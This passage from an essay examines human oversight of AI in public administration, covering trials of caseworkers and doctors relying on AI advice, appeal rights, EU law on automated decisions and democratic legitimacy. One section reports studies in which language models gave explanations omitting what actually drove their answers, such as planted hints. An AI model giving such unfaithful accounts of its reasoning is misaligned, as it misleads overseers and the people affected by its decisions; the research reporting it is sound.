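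*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in one experiment. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult questions about food stamps, the American scheme that helps poor households buy food. They showed 94 of the caseworkers, chosen at random, a chatbot's suggested answer with each question. They had prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so that each caseworker's chatbot was right between 53% and 100% of the time. The findings therefore don't depend on how good any particular chatbot was.

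Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without help and 76% with the best chatbots. Those chatbots were right at least 96% of the time, so copying every answer would have added another 20 points. On the questions used to test bad advice, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points overall and cut it by about two-thirds on the easy ones. The caseworkers apparently couldn't tell good advice from bad, since their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its actual accuracy.

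The test probably made reviewing harder than it is at work, because the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. A caseworker who can open the policy manual can check the chatbot's answers against it.

An AI's citations can mislead the person checking its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 skin doctors answered questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, and in only eight of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Still, the doctors sometimes gave up correct answers even though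 they had committed to them before seeing the AI's, a safeguard that officials sometimes propose for reviewers.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews other medical trials. In one, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. In a 2026 trial, doctors using AI did better than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. If that pattern holds in a public office, accuracy alone will not justify paying for a human reviewer.

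Extra time may help officials as much as software does. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Eight officials worked through old claims, using the model in alternate weeks. All eight called it useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could be chance, and quality reviewers who did not know when the model had been used saw no clear improvement.

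The reviewers preferred the model's own drafts to those the office had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. If the agency had made only this comparison, it might have bought the system. But the reviewers also preferred the drafts that officials wrote without the model during the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These officials may have done better because they had no backlog, because they were more skilled than average, or because they took more care knowing that researchers were watching.

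Green proposes instead that an agency be required to publish a written justification and get democratic approval before using an algorithm for serious decisions. The justification would include evidence that the agency's reviewers can do what it expects of them. The trials in Wisconsin, Los Angeles and Colorado show that agencies can obtain such evidence. Green's proposal would also make it harder to blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer given two minutes per file is in that position, and whoever set that limit is a better person to hold responsible.

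### What an appeal needs

Agency reviewers choose which decisions to check, but an appeal starts with the person affected by a decision, who must first know about it. In 2013 Michigan introduced software to detect unemployment benefit fraud. According to Magesh and colleagues, it led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. Many did not see the notice in time because the agency had sent it to an online account they no longer used.

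The notice also has to give reasons specific enough for a claimant to answer. She can't dispute "Your income does not match our records," but if the letter names the employer and the dates, she can reply that she left that job in November. Food stamp applicants interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) had trouble understanding decision letters and found that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently. Some hoped a language model could explain how the rules applied to them. This could help, provided the explanation matches what the agency did.

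An agency that accepts an appeal has to correct the data as well as the decision. The Harris County magistrate who knew why a defendant had missed court could release him, but the missed date will count against him the next time a court calculates his risk unless somebody amends the database.

Finally, the person has to be able to reach someone with the power to change the result. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studies Missouri's food stamp phone lines, using records from a lawsuit. Eligible people can lose benefits because they can't get through for a required interview. The study estimates that one call centre with 52 staff would have needed 194 to keep the average wait under a minute. A standard staffing formula gives only 125, because it assumes that people who hang up don't call back. A right of appeal may be just as hard to use if it depends on an overloaded phone line.

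In Colorado, claimants and employers can appeal to an administrative law judge, and officials also audit a random sample of decisions each quarter. Audits matter because many people never appeal a mistake, whether software or an official made it. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp refusals are incorrect.

Predictions are harder to contest than rules. Someone who is denied benefits under a written rule can dispute the facts or the reading of the law. A defendant with a high risk score can correct his record, but he can't easily refute the claim that 30% of people with that record reoffend. He needs a decision-maker who will also consider facts the score leaves out.

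### Stated reasons and the process behind them

A language model can give reasons for any decision, but they may have little to do with how it reached that decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about 25% of the time. The figure may differ for current models.

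People's stated reasons can be just as unreliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on American trademark cases, in which courts decide whether consumers might confuse two products. The courts claim to weigh up to 13 factors, but two appear to settle the outcome. In a 1975 study, judges said they considered many things when setting bail but relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended.

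Reasons are still useful to someone who appeals, because a tribunal can check them without knowing how a model or an official produced them. If an office says that a man resigned voluntarily, the tribunal can check whether his employer had stopped paying him and whether the law treats resigning for that reason as involuntary.

Checking the reasons in a decision letter won't reveal an improper influence that the letter leaves out, such as the claimant's foreign name. To find that, an auditor could submit 1,000 old files to the automated system twice, changing only the names, and count how many results change. This test is much harder to run on officials, because people remember files and may notice the test. An agency should therefore give claimants reasons and give independent auditors access to the system.

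### The law in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, as Estonia does for unemployment benefit. The European Commission's proposed rewording of Article 22, published in November 2025, would keep that exception.

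European data protection authorities have said that an agency cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders, who then decided whom to refuse. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An employment office whose counsellors nearly always follow a score could face the same argument.

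In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough. A plausible explanation written afterwards by a language model would presumably not be enough either.

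The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in public benefits, policing and courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell individuals that they are using AI (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

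These duties do not apply yet. They were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including public benefits, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

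The EU AI Act's oversight rules match what a reviewer needs fairly well, but they don't clearly require an agency to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which Green would require. The act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a European version of Robodebt's income averaging, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

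### In whose name

Suppose a system makes fewer mistakes than any official and everyone it turns down gets a proper appeal. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, would still object to using it widely in place of public officials. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on the result.
2. Public decisions are like this, because officials make them in the name of everyone.
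3. A decision counts as made in our name only if it is transparent, open to participation and open to challenge.
4. AI algorithms often fail these conditions, for structural reasons that progress will not remove.
5. So extensive use of AI distances the public from decisions that ought to be its own.

Much of the argument depends on step 4, which fits some systems better than others. Estonia's parliament debated and published the rule that its benefit software applies, and an applicant can contest the result. Transparency and participation are harder to achieve with a statistical model whose weights nobody chose. But a caseworker's private hunch isn't transparent or open to participation either, so decisions made by officials don't automatically meet these conditions.

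In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (2022), Ludvig Beckman and colleagues apply a theory on which an official decision is legitimate only if it serves the lawmakers' ends and rests on reasons that fit those ends and that the public can know. They argue that decisions determined by machine learning do not meet this standard, because they result from opaque statistical operations. A refused applicant might learn only that people with similar records tended to do badly, which isn't a ground the law recognises. Beckman and his colleagues accept that the risk varies with how an agency uses the system, and that institutions around it can help to supply reasons.

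The standard is also demanding for lawmakers. Diane Coyle argues in the Brookings article that many policies are compromises whose aims nobody states. Politicians can agree on the criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether the priority is saving jobs or getting the loans repaid, but an algorithm requires that choice. A rejected firm could then learn how the system scored it and still find no public reason why repayment mattered more than jobs.

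One reply to both arguments is that legislators can authorise an automated system as they authorise an agency. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates, which affect who loses a job and who can afford a house. Citizens don't vote on each rate, and few could follow the models behind it. If the bank's power is legitimate because parliament set its aim and can change the law, an automated system's power could be legitimate for the same reason.

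A central bank is a good comparison, but it also has a governor who must explain its decisions and whom the government can eventually replace. Software can't take responsibility in this way, so the authorisation has to name somebody who can give the reasons for a decision and change the system. The head of the Estonian fund can point to the clause of the statute that an applicant failed to meet. An agency head could also defend a risk score used only to decide whom counsellors call first, if parliament had approved its target. But if the agency used an opaque model to refuse someone a benefit, its head might be unable to name any legal ground for the refusal, and parliament's approval would not provide one.

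Approval can also go out of date. If a supplier replaces the model, citizens will be subject to a system that lawmakers did not authorise. A legislature could deal with this by approving a particular version and requiring new tests after each change.

A vote does not make every decision legitimate. In *What is legitimate decision support?*, Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022) give the example of a majority that votes to deny a minority schooling and health insurance. They argue that advisers must justify their advice in a way that convinces the people they deal with, and actively look for as many different counterarguments as they can. New York's fire department once commissioned a study of where to put its stations. The study was a technical success, but political and trade union opposition greatly reduced its effect.

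Authorisation is weakest when it lets an AI system choose the goals of policy. John Locke argued in the 17th century that a legislature cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people gave it the power to make laws, not to appoint other lawmakers. Modern parliaments delegate much of their rule-making, so few governments follow Locke strictly. But a parliament that let an AI system decide how much to spend on jobseekers, and for what purpose, would give up the debate that, on Dorfman and Harel's account, makes such a decision public. Parliament could take the power back at any time. Until it did, a citizen who wanted a larger training budget could try to persuade members to take back the power, but not to vote for the budget itself.
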